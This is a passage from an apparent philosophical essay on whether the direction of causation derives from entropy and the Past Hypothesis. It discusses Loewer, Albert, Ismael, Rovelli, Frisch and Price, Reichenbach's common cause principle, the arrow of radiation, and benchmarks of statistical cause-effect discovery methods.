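We could make an assumption like this separately for every cup. Loewer objects that this would only move the mistake back in time, because we would get wrong answers, or none, about what happened before the cream went in. He therefore makes a single assumption about the whole universe. He argues that this doesn't presuppose a difference between past and future, because he assumes only that one end of the universe's history is special. We can call that end the "past" if the assumption also explains why we remember things in that direction and act in the other.

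Loewer considers the Past Hypothesis a law of nature. On Lewis's theory, the laws are the statements in whichever true system best combines simplicity with information, and adding the hypothesis makes the system much more informative and only slightly less simple. Price thinks that such an improbable initial state needs an explanation. Loewer answers that if the hypothesis is a law, the state was not improbable, and the hypothesis needs no more explanation than any other law. This won't satisfy someone who wants to know why the universe has that law, but deriving causal direction requires only that the hypothesis be true.

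### Footprints

A footprint on a beach is a record of someone walking there only if the sand was damp and smooth beforehand. Albert calls this a "ready condition". We know about the sand's earlier state from other records, such as tide tables and our own memories, but these need ready conditions too. The Past Hypothesis stops this regress, which is why Albert calls it "the mother of all ready conditions". Without it, the footprint would be more likely to have come from a chance movement of the sand than from a foot. We know of no such condition at the other end of time, so nothing on the beach today is a record of who will walk there tomorrow. Loewer says the hypothesis removes an obstacle to beaches and cameras carrying reliable information about the past, but doesn't explain why they exist.

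He then applies the same probabilities to decisions. He treats a decision as an event in the brain too small for the present macrostate to settle. "If I decided on D, the chance of B would be x" is true when

P(B | M & D) = x

where M is the macrostate at the time of the decision, and the probability comes from the three assumptions. Suppose you see footprints on a beach at noon and are deciding whether to rake the sand. These probabilities are invented:

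| | You decide to rake | You decide not to rake |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walked here this morning | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The sand is smooth at one o'clock | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raking destroys the footprints, but they were there at noon, and M includes them. Your decision therefore makes a large difference to the later sand but doesn't affect the earlier walker.

### Screening off the past

In *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, Ismael (2023) turns this into a claim about causation that doesn't mention decisions. She starts from interventionism, which she regards as neutral about the direction of time. Scientists usually cut a variable off from its past causes and look for later changes, but they could also cut it off from later variables and ask what would change earlier. Without a low-entropy past, she says, the results in one direction would exactly mirror those in the other.

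The Past Hypothesis breaks the symmetry. Let E be a past event that left macroscopic records, I a local intervention now, M the rest of the present macrostate, and PH the Past Hypothesis. Then, with overwhelming probability,

P(E | M & PH & I) = P(E | M & PH)

Given the records and the low-entropy past, an intervention now doesn't change the probability of a past event, just as a barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm once the air pressure is known. If someone presses a fake footprint into the sand, the photographs and memories of an empty beach are still there, so the fake doesn't make it any more likely that someone walked there yesterday. The same doesn't hold for future events, because there are no records of them.

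In Ismael's view, the same thing is an effect when we look forward from its cause and a record when we look back to that cause. Digging a ditch creates an ordered arrangement of soil that will take years to decay, so the ditch is both an effect of the digging and a record of it. On this view, influence would run towards the future wherever entropy rises in this way, with or without people.

### A stone falls into a pond

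Rovelli reaches a similar conclusion from a single event. At time zero a stone hits a calm pond, and rings of waves spread out until the water is calm again. Suppose we want to know what would have happened without the stone. We can't work this out from the laws of mechanics until we specify the state of the water at some time, and there are two natural choices.

We can keep the pond's history before time zero as it was. The water is then quiet at time zero, nothing hits it, and it stays quiet.

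We can instead keep everything after time zero as it was. Rings of waves then spread out from a point that nothing has hit. The laws allow this if the water was already moving in just the right way. For example, ripples might have started at the banks, converged on that point and spread out again.

Both histories obey the laws of mechanics. The second looks absurd because we know that undisturbed water settles down, and here it stays agitated for no reason. That knowledge comes from thermodynamics, which relies on a macroscopic description of the water and on entropy having been low in the past. So when we ask what difference the stone made, we hold the past fixed and let the future vary, and we find that the stone made the waves.

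The stone has this effect because it is far from equilibrium with the water. Rovelli's condition is

E ≫ kT

where E is the stone's kinetic energy, T is the temperature of the water and k is Boltzmann's constant. The product kT is roughly the energy of a single molecule's random motion. At 17°C it is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 100-gram stone moving at five metres per second has 1.25 joules, some 300 billion billion times as much. That energy first goes into the waves and then ends up as heat spread through the pond, a process that never happens in reverse.

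Causal direction vanishes in two limiting cases. In the first, the object falling into the pond has an energy of only about kT, as a single molecule does. The pond's molecules already jostle each other with about that much energy, so the pond would be in equilibrium before and after, with no trace of the impact. In the second, the mechanics is described without coarse-graining, as in Rovelli's example of two colliding stones. An alternative history with the same future as the actual one is then no less plausible than one with the same past.

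Rovelli thinks he can prove that every case is like the pond. He argues that causation has a direction in time and that the entropy gradient is the only source of such a direction compatible with physics, so causation must get its direction from there. The second premise is the weak point. Maudlin denies it because he thinks time itself has a direction, and theories in which quantum states randomly collapse may have a direction in their laws. Albert has suggested that random collapses could replace the probability postulate, but according to Loewer we would still need the Past Hypothesis to get histories that branch towards the future.

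### Which way do the branches point?

Loewer pictures the possible large-scale histories of the world as a tree. The present macrostate is compatible with either rain or sunshine tomorrow, but puddles and weather reports leave little doubt about yesterday's weather, so the tree has many branches towards the future and few towards the past. Mathias Frisch criticised both this picture and Albert's account in *Does a Low-Entropy Constraint Prevent Us from Influencing the Past?* (2007). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the tree may instead have more branches towards the past than towards the future. High-entropy macrostates contain vastly more microstates than low-entropy ones, so ordinary processes tend to lead from many different beginnings to the same end.

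One of Frisch's examples is a box with two connected chambers. All the gas starts either on the left or on the right, and an hour later it fills both chambers evenly. The gas now looks the same whichever side it started on, and the two cases may differ only in tiny details of the molecules' motion. Frisch argues that if small present differences can correspond to such large past ones, then on this account a tiny change now could cause the gas to have started on the other side.

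The model of choice in *Agency in Physics* (Rovelli 2020) illustrates both sides of the dispute. A warm "agent" occasionally touches one of N cooler objects that are all at the same temperature. Heat flows into whichever object it touches, so a single macrostate is followed by N possible ones. The outcome contains log₂ N bits of new information (three bits for eight objects), which Rovelli argues requires a rise in entropy. Without a difference in temperature there could be no choice. So far, the branches point towards the future. But the objects also exchange heat with each other, and after a while they are all at the same temperature again. The N branches have merged, and someone who examines the objects can't tell which one the agent touched.

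Frisch therefore seems to be right that histories look more like a web than a tree. But Loewer's rule for decisions doesn't require a tree structure. Suppose that the evenly spread gas is equally likely to have come from either side. The chance that it started on the left is then one half whether or not you decide to open a window. The past is uncertain, but its probabilities don't depend on your decision. The objection is stronger against Albert. Of the lawful microstates in which you act differently, he picks the one *closest* to the actual microstate and asks what happened in its past. Nothing guarantees that the gas started on the same side in that past as in the actual one.

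### Atlantis, a carp and a pianist

Ismael's argument applies only to past events that left records. In *Backward Causation*, Stradis (2022) uses an example from the philosopher Douglas Kutach to explain what this means for Albert. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no trace, and that you are now keeping your fingers still. In the closest alternative, you click them. The present macrostate in that alternative also contains no trace of Atlantis, and almost none of the microstates that fit it have Atlantis in their past. So if you had clicked your fingers, Atlantis would probably never have existed, which by Albert's test means that keeping your fingers still caused Atlantis to exist.

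Albert accepts the result and replies that nobody could verify such a case, since all the evidence would suggest that there was no Atlantis. Loewer's better reply is that, given the present macrostate, the probability that Atlantis existed is equally tiny whether or not you click your fingers, so your decision makes no difference to it. Albert's test gives the strange result because it uses the full truth about the real past but only a probability about the alternative one.

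Stradis defends Albert in a different way. If the argument worked for Atlantis, it would work for every forgotten event, such as the splash of a particular carp in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty, and everything we do would cause countless past events. But Stradis thinks that records disperse rather than vanish. The splash makes waves, which startle a dragonfly, which a frog then eats. The fed frog alone is very poor evidence of the splash, but each record produces several more, and Stradis argues that together they still make the splash highly probable. This is plausible over a few minutes or days but much less certain over 1,000 years, because the later records all descend from the same few early ones, and many will have become too slight to show up in any macrostate.

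Frisch gives another case, in which the agent would know about the influence. A pianist is playing a piece in which a melody comes twice, followed by a different ending each time. She has forgotten whether she has played the melody once or twice, but she always plays the piece correctly. If she now plays the first ending, she has almost certainly played the melody once, and if she plays the second, twice. If her choice is the only record of how often she has played the melody, she seems to control that number. In a similar case from Fernandes, an expert fly-swatter gets paid if a camera shows that a fly has just gone past.

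Ismael answers that the dependence disappears once the choice is an intervention. If the pianist tossed a coin to decide which ending to play, we could learn nothing about the past from the ending, just as we can learn nothing about the weather from a pinned needle. This is true, but it relies on cutting the choice off from *earlier* variables. If entropy alone gives causation its direction, that direction should also appear when we cut the choice off from later variables and keep its links to the past. The pianist's choice then still depends on how often she has played the melody. Answering this version requires denying that the choice is the only record, as Stradis does. He points out that there must be traces in her brain for the choice to depend on, and probably others in the air currents and in the light that has left the room. Ismael's answer therefore needs support from Stradis's.

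### A special state at the end of time

If a low-entropy beginning explains why we can't affect the past, then a low-entropy end should stop us from affecting the future. Price and Weslake think it plainly wouldn't. If God told us that the universe would return to an equally low-entropy state in fifteen billion years, we would still see a point in deciding what to have for dinner.

They also argue that a closer constraint might give us new powers. For example, a traveller in Aleppo might know that Death will meet her at noon, either there or in Damascus, and that Death is already on the road to the right city. By choosing whether to board the plane to Damascus, she seems to influence where Death was walking earlier that morning. Similarly, the Past Hypothesis might let us influence distant parts of the present through the past. If you had lifted a finger, some atoms would have been in slightly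 different places billions of years ago, and those differences could have grown large by today. Loewer accepts that present decisions are correlated with the microscopic past, but he denies that this gives us control, because nobody could know which past details go with which decision.

The argument about God's announcement shows that a constraint on one end of time is not enough by itself to give causation a direction. But Albert, Loewer and Ismael can reply that the Past Hypothesis matters because its consequences are still visible in a world that is far from equilibrium and full of records. A special state in the remote future need not leave any sign today, since its approach might become noticeable only near the end. People living close to that end might find "records" of what was about to happen, and it is much less obvious that they would deliberate about the future as we do.

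### Does the early universe have an entropy?

Physicists know how to measure the range of microstates that realise a macrostate for a gas in a box, but they have no agreed way to do this for the whole universe, where the geometry of space and time also varies. John Earman has argued that in general relativity the entropy of the early universe has no clear meaning. Describing the early state as both smooth and low in entropy also needs care, because a smoothly spread gas in a box has high entropy. The smooth early universe counts as a low-entropy state only because gravity tends to pull matter into clumps. Loewer himself says that someone still has to work out how the theory fits with current accounts of spacetime and quantum mechanics.

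Ismael replies that her argument doesn't depend on Albert's version of the theory. Any account that correctly predicts how cups of coffee, beaches and ponds behave will imply that there are records of the past and not of the future, and the direction of causation follows from that. This seems right about the direction, but until physicists have such an account for the whole universe, the derivation starts from an observed pattern (everything around us used to be further from equilibrium) and not from an exactly stated law.

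### Direction without a theory of causes

If the derivation works, the direction of causation is no more fundamental than the direction in which cream mixes. It would depend on how the universe happened to begin, and a region in equilibrium would have no causal direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers reverse the explanation and use causal direction to explain the statistics. Daniel Hausman and Woodward, for example, hold that the initial conditions of a process are uncorrelated *because* they have no common cause.

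The derivation also doesn't explain what makes one event a cause of another. Loewer leaves that for later work, but he notes that his rule for events other than decisions seems to make it true that if there had been a nuclear war, someone would have pressed the button. Without a further account of causal priority, this suggests that the war would have caused the pressing. The derivation doesn't settle whether the direction is an artefact of how we coarse-grain the world, either.

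An entropy-based account of causal direction is also hard to extend to single particles. When a photon passes through one polarising filter and then another, physicists find it natural to say that its state between the two depends on the first filter and not on the second. Price and Weslake point out that a direction based on large-scale statistics does not support this judgement. One could define the direction of causation everywhere by the rise of entropy, but this would be a stipulation much like Hume's. If only statistics prevented us from influencing the past, one might also expect experimenters who manipulate single particles to influence it sometimes, but no experiment has clearly shown this. A defender can answer that the experimenters, their instruments and their records are all large and far from equilibrium. That may explain why nobody can send a message into the past, but it does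 not give the photon between the filters a causal direction of its own.

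## Does causal direction appear where nobody acts?

If the direction of causation came only from agents' need to choose means to their ends, we should find no sign of it in records of events that nobody manipulated. But such records often seem to show a direction. Any two of the height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the length of the pole's shadow determine the third, yet we say that the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, mentions the suggestion, which he attributes to Carl Hempel and Huw Price, that this direction reflects our interests, but he looks for it in the measurements. As the sun moves during the day, it changes the shadow, as an experimenter would by altering the shadow alone, and the pole's height stays the same.

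### Reichenbach's common cause principle

Two geysers a mile apart erupt at irregular intervals, but almost always at the same time. Anyone who noticed this would suspect a common source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* uses this example to illustrate the principle, which in full is that if simultaneous events A and B are correlated and neither causes the other, then an earlier event C makes each of them more likely and screens them off from each other, meaning that they are uncorrelated both when C occurs and when it doesn't.

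Sometimes conditioning on one event is not enough to make two correlated events independent. For example, two strangers who both dislike crowded trains and trains without a dining car will tend to skip the same 8 a.m. train. Their choices become independent only given both whether the train is crowded and whether it has a dining car.

In *The Common Cause Principle*, Arntzenius (1993) proved a restricted version of the principle from an assumption about how processes start. Reichenbach's example of two actors who share their meals shows how the proof works. Suppose that whether each actor falls ill depends on the food and on the initial state of his own body, and that the two initial states are independent of each other and of the food.

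1. Given the quality of the food, the first actor's illness depends only on his own initial state, a, and the second actor's only on his, b.
2. The probability that both fall ill is therefore the sum of P(a & b) over all the pairs of states in which both do.
3. Because the initial states are independent, P(a & b) = P(a) × P(b), so the sum splits into the probability that the first falls ill times the probability that the second does.

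If the food is bad one day in ten, and bad food makes each actor ill half the time, both will be ill on 2.5% of days, ten times as often as if their illnesses were unconnected. On days with bad food, both are ill 25% of the time, which is 50% of 50%. The food therefore screens off one illness from the other, because on those days one actor's illness doesn't make the other's any more likely.

The proof doesn't mention agents, interventions or causes. It assumes that the initial states are independent, but not that the final states are. After a bad meal, the states of the two bodies are correlated, so the argument can't be run backward from evening to morning. This difference between initial and final states is the source of the *fork asymmetry*, which Dowe used to give causation its direction. Reichenbach held that if a pair has a screening event on only one side in time, that event always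 comes before the pair, so the fork is open toward the future.

Physicists used this kind of reasoning in 2016, when they announced the first detection of gravitational waves. The two LIGO detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, had recorded strongly correlated signals at almost the same moment, and the physicists concluded that two black holes had collided. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they could not have derived this from general relativity alone, since that would have required knowing the exact state of everything in a sphere many light-years across, and they had data from only two places on Earth.

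The equations also allow a history with no collision, in which a gravitational wave came in from all directions, converged on a point in empty space and spread out again as if black holes had collided there. Nobody takes this history seriously, because it would require an extremely precise correlation between conditions in distant parts of space. But the collision produces an equally precise correlation between distant places afterwards, and this seems unremarkable. Nobody can act on black holes that far away, so the difference between the two cases doesn't come from anyone's ability to do so.

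### A screening event that comes later

Arntzenius also found an objection to Reichenbach's asymmetry. If the laws are deterministic, the complete state of the world at any time fixes its complete state at every other time. So if the food was bad yesterday, the positions and velocities of particles today meet some condition that they would not have met if the food had been good. This later condition screens off the two illnesses from each other as well as the food does. Every fork then closes on the future side too, so the asymmetry disappears.

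The usual reply is that the later condition is too spread out to be the kind of event anyone had in mind. The quality of the food is a fact about one pot of stew, while the later condition involves the actors' bodies, the washing-up water, the air in the room and everything these have touched since. Arntzenius himself notes that the earlier screening event in his proof is confined to the shared system, while the later one is generally spread over all three systems and whatever they later interact with.

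This reply is hard to turn into a rule, however. Arntzenius shows that counting only events large enough to see can give the wrong causal direction. In his example, Cleopatra puts a single molecule of a deadly poison into each of 100 goblets of wine and orders 100 slaves to drink half a goblet each. The slaves who swallow the molecule die, and just before they die both their hands turn red. The reddening of the left hand is therefore correlated with the reddening of the right. The molecule's earlier position screens off this correlation, but nobody can see it. The only visible event that screens off the correlation is death, which comes afterwards.

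Although the molecule is tiny, it counts as the common cause because it is in one place. But requiring common causes to be local doesn't always work either. Laundry dries slowly on the same days that planes need longer to take off, because damp air affects both. This explanation assumes that the air at the airport is about as damp as the air in town, which happens because the air mixes, not because of any single local event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that the principle is approximate and depends partly on how we divide the world into separate objects. It is most reliable when one process splits into two that stay apart in space, as when a gravitational wave travels to two detectors.

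### Waves that spread and waves that converge

Light spreads out from a star, but we never see light converge on a star from all directions unless someone has arranged it. Yet the wave equation for light is time-reversal invariant. For a wave centred on one point, it has these two solutions:

outgoing wave: f(t − r/c) / r

incoming wave: f(t + r/c) / r

Here r is the distance from the centre, t is time, c is the speed of light and f is the shape of the pulse. Dividing by r makes the wave weaker as it spreads.

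Physicists often calculate a field by working out the response to a single disturbance at one point, called a *Green's function*, and then adding up the responses to all the disturbances. For ripples on a pond, the Green's function describes the rings made by one pebble. The *retarded* version places the response after the disturbance, and the *advanced* version places it before. Either can describe any field, as long as one adds suitable "free" waves that don't come from any of the sources:

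total field = retarded waves + free waves coming in

total field = advanced waves + free waves going out

Suppose a lamp in dark, empty space flashes once at noon. One light-second away, the flash is visible one second after noon. The retarded description contains only the lamp's outgoing wave. In the advanced description, the lamp's wave passes the same place one second *before* noon. It was dark there at that time, so a free wave has to cancel the lamp's wave. The free wave shrinks towards the lamp, reaches it at the instant of the flash, and spreads out again as the visible flash. Both descriptions give the same field everywhere, but the advanced one requires a free wave that matches the lamp perfectly.

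According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mathias Frisch uses this difference to decide which description is causal. He treats the initial state as the independent disturbances of a structural causal model and the retarded Green's functions as its equations. This works because incoming waves are generally independent of how the sources will behave. If the advanced functions were the equations, the final state would have to serve as the disturbances, which would not be independent because outgoing waves are correlated with the sources they came from.

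In 1909, Walter Ritz and Albert Einstein published a short joint statement of their disagreement about what explains the asymmetry. Ritz thought that nature allows only retarded waves, and that this restriction is one source of the second law of thermodynamics. Einstein thought that irreversibility depends entirely on probability. Einstein's view may not have been settled, since the encyclopedia cites one of his papers from that year in support of each side.

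John Earman defends a modern version of Einstein's argument, in which converging waves don't occur because they would require wildly improbable coordination between distant places. Price calls this kind of argument a "double standard". When a pebble falls into a pond, points all around it rise and fall together, and they are just as coordinated as the points in a ring of ripples that closes in on a center. The outgoing ring doesn't seem improbable to us, because we think the pebble accounts for it. Someone who didn't already assume that earlier events explain later ones would have no reason to treat the two rings differently.

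Price's objection shows that probability alone can't explain the arrow of radiation, but it doesn't show that the arrow is unreal or that people created it. Someone on Einstein's side can accept, as a basic fact about the universe, that incoming waves are uncoordinated and outgoing waves are coordinated.

Price and Hartry Field both regard the asymmetry of radiation as purely large-scale. The encyclopedia objects that physicists also apply it to single charged particles. They describe an accelerating electron as losing energy by radiating, not as drawing extra energy from the field around it. If this is right, time has a direction even at a scale where it is hard to derive one from entropy. But the equations also allow an electron to gain energy from a wave that converges on it in the right way, so the electron may lose energy because such waves are absent rather than because of anything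 in the electron itself.

### Telling cause from effect in two columns of numbers

Reichenbach's principle needs at least three variables, but statisticians also try to find the direction of causation from records of only two. Suppose storms in two valleys feed a lake. Each valley has an even chance of a storm on any day, independently of the other, and each storm raises the lake by one centimetre. Let X be 1 if the north valley has a storm and 0 if not, let N be the same for the south valley, and let Y be the day's rise in the lake in centimetres. Then Y = X + N, the same arithmetic as for Ann's and Ben's marbles.

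| Rise in the lake (Y) | Share of days | Storm in the north (X) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 25% | never |
| 1 cm | 50% | on half of these days |
| 2 cm | 25% | always |

A statistician who has records of X and Y, but not of N, can test both directions. If the storm causes the rise, Y should equal some function of X plus noise that is independent of X. The records fit this model, because Y − X is 0 or 1 equally often whether or not there was a storm in the north. If the rise causes the storm, X should equal some function of Y plus noise that is independent of Y. No function fits, because the amount of noise depends on Y. When the lake rises by 0 or 2 centimetres, X has only one possible value, so there is no noise, but when it rises by 1 centimetre, X can be either 0 or 1.

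The test doesn't always work. Suppose that X and N are amounts of rain that follow identical bell-shaped "normal" distributions. The best estimate of X from Y is then Y/2, and the error is

X − Y/2 = (X − N)/2

For normal distributions, this error is independent of Y, so the model with the lake as the cause fits just as well. For the all-or-nothing storms, the error depends on Y, since it is always zero when Y is 0 or 2 and never zero when Y is 1. The test also fails if one allows any function and any kind of noise, because one can then always construct a model in the reverse direction, as with the extra coin toss in the marble example.

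Even in the normal case, pumping water into the lake would not bring rain to the valley. So the direction of causation can't be the same thing as the asymmetry that the test detects. The asymmetry is at most a sign of that direction, and sometimes the sign is missing.

### How accurate the methods are

Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, collected 100 pairs of real variables from 37 datasets in meteorology, biology, economics and other fields. One pair is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Altitude is the cause, since moving a station up a mountain would make its readings colder, but heating the station would not change its altitude. A method has to infer the causal direction from the data alone. It can assume that one variable causes the other, that they have no common cause and don't affect each other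 in a loop, and that nobody selected the cases in a misleading way. A test of additive noise like the one for the lake was right 63% of the time, give or take ten points, compared with 50% for guessing.

Newer methods do better, though mostly on artificial data. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (Klippert, Huynh and Marx, 2026) presents a method that lets the size of the noise vary with the cause. It was right about every pair in several artificial collections but about only 72% of the real pairs, where the ten methods compared ranged from 46% to 77%. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (Daniušis, 2026) compares eleven methods on 99 of the real pairs and reports accuracies from 53% to 80%. The best method's confidence interval, 71% to 87%, was well above chance but overlapped with those of several others.

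Scores on artificial data can be misleading. Daniušis also tried a rule that uses only each variable's own distribution, not the relation between them. It was right at least 92% of the time on five artificial collections, but only 26% on the real pairs. The simulated causes and effects evidently had differently shaped distributions, so a method could tell them apart without detecting anything about causation.

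Published scores on the real pairs can also be too high. Stienstra's *One Ruler* (2026) reran several methods without tuning and made each one give an answer for every pair. They scored between 55% and 77%. One method fell from a published accuracy of 82% to 77%, because the published figure left out pairs on which it gave no answer. Leaving out pairs matters because many may show no clear direction. In *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025), a statistical test could not determine the direction for more than 60 of 98 pairs, perhaps because their relationships were close to linear. It was right about 70% of the time on the rest.

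Stienstra's own method was to sort one variable by the other and measure how much a standard file-compression program could shrink the resulting list. If temperature depends on altitude plus some noise, a list of temperatures ordered by altitude should be smoother, and so more compressible, than a list of altitudes ordered by temperature. The method identified the correct causal direction about 75% of the time, but it failed a test that Stienstra had specified in advance. When a relationship is perfectly reversible and has no noise, neither direction should have an advantage, so the method should have been right half the time. It was right only 28% of the time, so it responds partly to the shape of the curve and not only to the direction of causation.

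The most impressive recent result comes from a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which lamps and polarisers affect various sensors. Its builders know how the parts affect each other, so they could draw the correct causal graph, which has 20 variables and 39 arrows. Klippert and colleagues gave several programs 10,000 sets of readings. Two programs trained on large amounts of simulated data produced causal orderings of the variables, one contradicting none of the arrows and the other contradicting one. The best conventional method contradicted 12. But people control the device's settings, so this is a weaker test than the weather stations of whether causal direction appears where nobody acts.

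Researchers can also test whether a method can identify if a recording is running forward or backward. In 2009 Jonas Peters and three colleagues fitted a model to a series in its original order and then in reverse. In the model, each value depends on earlier values plus noise. If the noise was independent of the earlier values in only one order, they took that to be the true order. They proved that this works for a standard class of models unless the noise is normally distributed. On recordings of electrical activity in the brain, the method often produced no result, but when it did, the result was mostly correct.

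### A link with thermodynamics

Dominik Janzing, Rafael Chaves and Bernhard Schölkopf argued in 2016 that these statistical asymmetries have the same source as the rise of entropy. They proposed that the initial state of a system normally contains no information about the law that will govern it, in the sense that knowing the law doesn't make it possible to describe the state more briefly. The final state can contain such information. Sunlight on its way to a face has no pattern that corresponds to the face, but the reflected light does, which is why a camera can photograph the face.

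Suppose a reversible law D turns an initial state s into a final state D(s). Anyone who knows D can then work out s from a description of D(s). But since knowing D doesn't shorten the description of s, the description of D(s) can't be shorter than the shortest description of s, apart from a small constant. The state can become more complicated, as when cream that was all on top mixes into droplets whose positions take much longer to list, but it can't become simpler. This resembles the second law of thermodynamics.

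In causal inference, the cause corresponds to the initial state, and the process that turns it into the effect corresponds to the law. Mooij and colleagues describe methods based on the corresponding assumption that the distribution of the cause contains no information about how the effect depends on it. For example, the distribution of weather stations' altitudes shouldn't contain information about how air cools with height, but the distribution of their temperatures may, because it results from both the altitudes and the cooling.

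If Janzing and his colleagues are right, the causal direction in a table of altitudes and temperatures and the direction in which cream mixes both come from an assumption about starting conditions. But their argument doesn't explain why the initial state, rather than the final one, should be independent of the law. If the final state were independent instead, the same reasoning applied in reverse would imply that states become simpler over time.

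### Which explains the other?

Philosophers who accept that initial conditions are independent still disagree about whether this independence explains the direction of causation or the reverse.

David Albert, Barry Loewer and Paul Horwich treat independence as more basic than causal direction. Horwich traced it to "microscopic chaos" in the early universe, meaning that the exact states of particles were spread at random over the possibilities. Arntzenius objected that not all microscopic quantities can be independent. If A and B are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, then A + B and A − B are not independent, because one of them is always zero when the other isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests a partial repair. Random microscopic conditions make the states of separate regions of space independent, and most of the correlations that interest us are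 between things in different places.

On this view, causal direction is less secure than the laws of physics, unless the randomness of the initial state counts as a law, as Loewer holds.

Daniel Hausman and James Woodward reverse the explanation and hold that storms in two valleys are independent because nothing earlier connects them. Judea Pearl similarly thinks that initial randomness is itself a causal assumption, so one can't use it to derive causal direction from something non-causal. Tim Maudlin's appeal to production belongs on the same side. Janzing and his colleagues leave open why independence is found at the beginning rather than the end. On these views, it is because things at the beginning have not yet influenced one another.

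The answer works only if things without a common cause are generally uncorrelated, which is close to the principle that needed explaining. In *As Time Goes By*, Glymour finds a similar assumption in Reichenbach's argument, which relies on a "No Fatalism" principle that later events cannot explain earlier correlations. Starting from such a principle already builds a direction into the theory.

Electromagnetism also provides a counterexample to the claim that things without a common cause are independent. By Maxwell's equations, the total electric flux through a closed surface must be proportional to the charge inside it at every moment, including the first moment of the universe, if there was one. At that moment, the field on the surface and the charge inside would have been correlated without any earlier common cause. A defender of Hausman and Woodward could reply that the field and the charge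 are not separate enough to count, but would then need a test for separateness that doesn't rely on the two being uncorrelated.

A perspectivalist can stay out of this dispute by accepting that the world has an asymmetry between initial and final conditions but denying that this asymmetry is what we mean by the direction from cause to effect. That leaves unexplained why the asymmetry and causal direction agree so well. Weinberger and colleagues point out that we can imagine a world where they don't agree, in which variables are often correlated even though they have no common cause and intervening on one never changes the other. In our world, the direction one infers from passive records usually matches what happens when someone intervenes.

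The perspectivalist may reply that we should expect this, because a coin toss that sets a barometer's needle is itself one of the independent initial conditions. This seems right, but if interventions work because they rely on an independence that also holds among storms and black holes, then the perspectivalist has conceded that agents use an asymmetry that existed before them. The perspectivalist can still claim that agents with the opposite orientation in time would swap the labels "cause" and "effect".

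## Would a differently placed observer see causes run backwards?

Perspectivalists can accept that the world has an asymmetry between initial and final conditions and still hold that agents facing the other way in time would call our effects "causes". Ludwig Boltzmann anticipated this idea in the 1890s, when he suggested that the universe as a whole might be in equilibrium, with no difference between the two directions of time, and that we might live in one of the rare regions where entropy happens to be low.

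Boltzmann compared "earlier" with "down". Space has no downward direction of its own, but people on Earth call the direction towards its centre "down". Someone in Spain and someone in New Zealand point in nearly opposite directions when they point down, and both are right. Similarly, Boltzmann thought, the inhabitants of any region of the universe would call the direction of lower entropy there "the past". If entropy in some distant region falls in our direction of time, its inhabitants would call "earlier" what we call "later", and on Boltzmann's view they would be right too.

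### Creatures who remember our future

Price makes a similar argument about causation. Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, quotes the main passages, which amount to this:

1. For all we know, there are regions of the universe where entropy falls in our direction of time.
2. Intelligent creatures there would probably have a reversed sense of time. They would remember what we call the future and try to influence what we call the past.
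3. They would think that causes run from our future to our past.
4. Their standpoint would be as valid as ours.
5. So the direction of causation depends on a standpoint, for us as well as for them.

The conclusion doesn't require such creatures to exist, only that they could.

Suppose a creature whose direction of time is opposite to ours strikes a match and lights a candle, which burns for an hour. In our direction of time, smoke and heat stream into a flame while a stub grows into a whole candle. Then a lit match meets the wick, the flame on the candle disappears, and the match returns to its box unused. The creature says that the match caused the flame. If we insist that causes come before their effects in our direction of time, we have to say that the smoke, the heat and the flame caused the lit match.

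Someone who thinks that time itself has a direction, as Tim Maudlin does, can reject step 4 and say that one party is wrong. They then have to explain how we know that it isn't us. Price and Weslake argue that if causal direction were something beyond physics, the same physics could have come with the opposite causal direction, and nobody could tell the difference. Maudlin answers that beings whose physical processes ran backwards would have no conscious experiences. But their brains would pass through the same states as ours in reverse order, with the velocities reversed. It is hard to see why that should remove the experiences unless one already believes that time has a direction.

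### Opening a window

In *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal*, Williams (2022) objects to step 3. In a world of falling entropy, the molecules have to move in exactly the right way, as they do when the egg in Elga's example uncooks, and which way is right depends on the exact forces between them. If those forces were very slightly stronger or weaker, the egg would stay cooked.

Suppose someone in such a world opens an office window. The disturbance spreads, as it did from the few molecules in the pan, until the whole world behaves like ours. Williams argues that causal claims, as interventionists understand them, don't apply in a world that no local intervention would leave intact. On this view, either the world contains no causes or, as Williams prefers to say, we can't judge whether it does, because our causal concepts developed to exploit independent variables, which such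 a world lacks.

Williams's argument traces the effects of opening the window in *our* direction of time. Elga's egg example shows that the same procedure, applied towards the past, drastically changes the history of an ordinary kitchen. Price's creatures would hold fixed what they remember and trace the change towards their own future, where opening a window disrupts events no more than it does here. The argument therefore shows that causes don't run towards lower entropy, but not that the creatures are wrong about the match.

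Williams also discusses the philosopher Matt Farr's view that causal order stays the same whichever way we describe a process in time. The causes are at the end of the process where the conditions are statistically independent. On this view, the match caused the flame for us as well as for the creature, although the match comes later in our time.

Williams objects that effects would then regularly precede their causes. Farr avoids this by letting causal order determine the direction of time, but he then has to deny that quantities that change under time reversal, such as momentum or the direction of a magnetic field, are both causal and genuine properties of a momentary state. Williams's objection seems less serious for a reversed region within a larger universe. A creature living there remembers striking the match before it saw the flame, so causes still come first in the time of anyone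 in that region.

### Why there are agents at all

Ismael grants, for the sake of argument, that reversed creatures are possible, but she denies that this makes causal direction a mere projection. In her 2023 paper, she compares agents to a turbine in a dam. The blades' mechanics explain why the turbine turns with the current and not against it. But the current also explains why the turbine exists, since people built it to exploit the flow.

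A deer that can read the signs of a recent lion hunt will probably live longer than one that can't. The signs carry information about the past only because entropy was lower then. Natural selection favours creatures that use such information, so the pattern exists before the agents and helps to explain them. Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, adds that an agent depends on the entropy gradient for both the free energy it needs to stay intact and the information that guides its behaviour. Creatures in a region where entropy increased in the opposite direction of time would depend on a gradient that ran opposite to ours.

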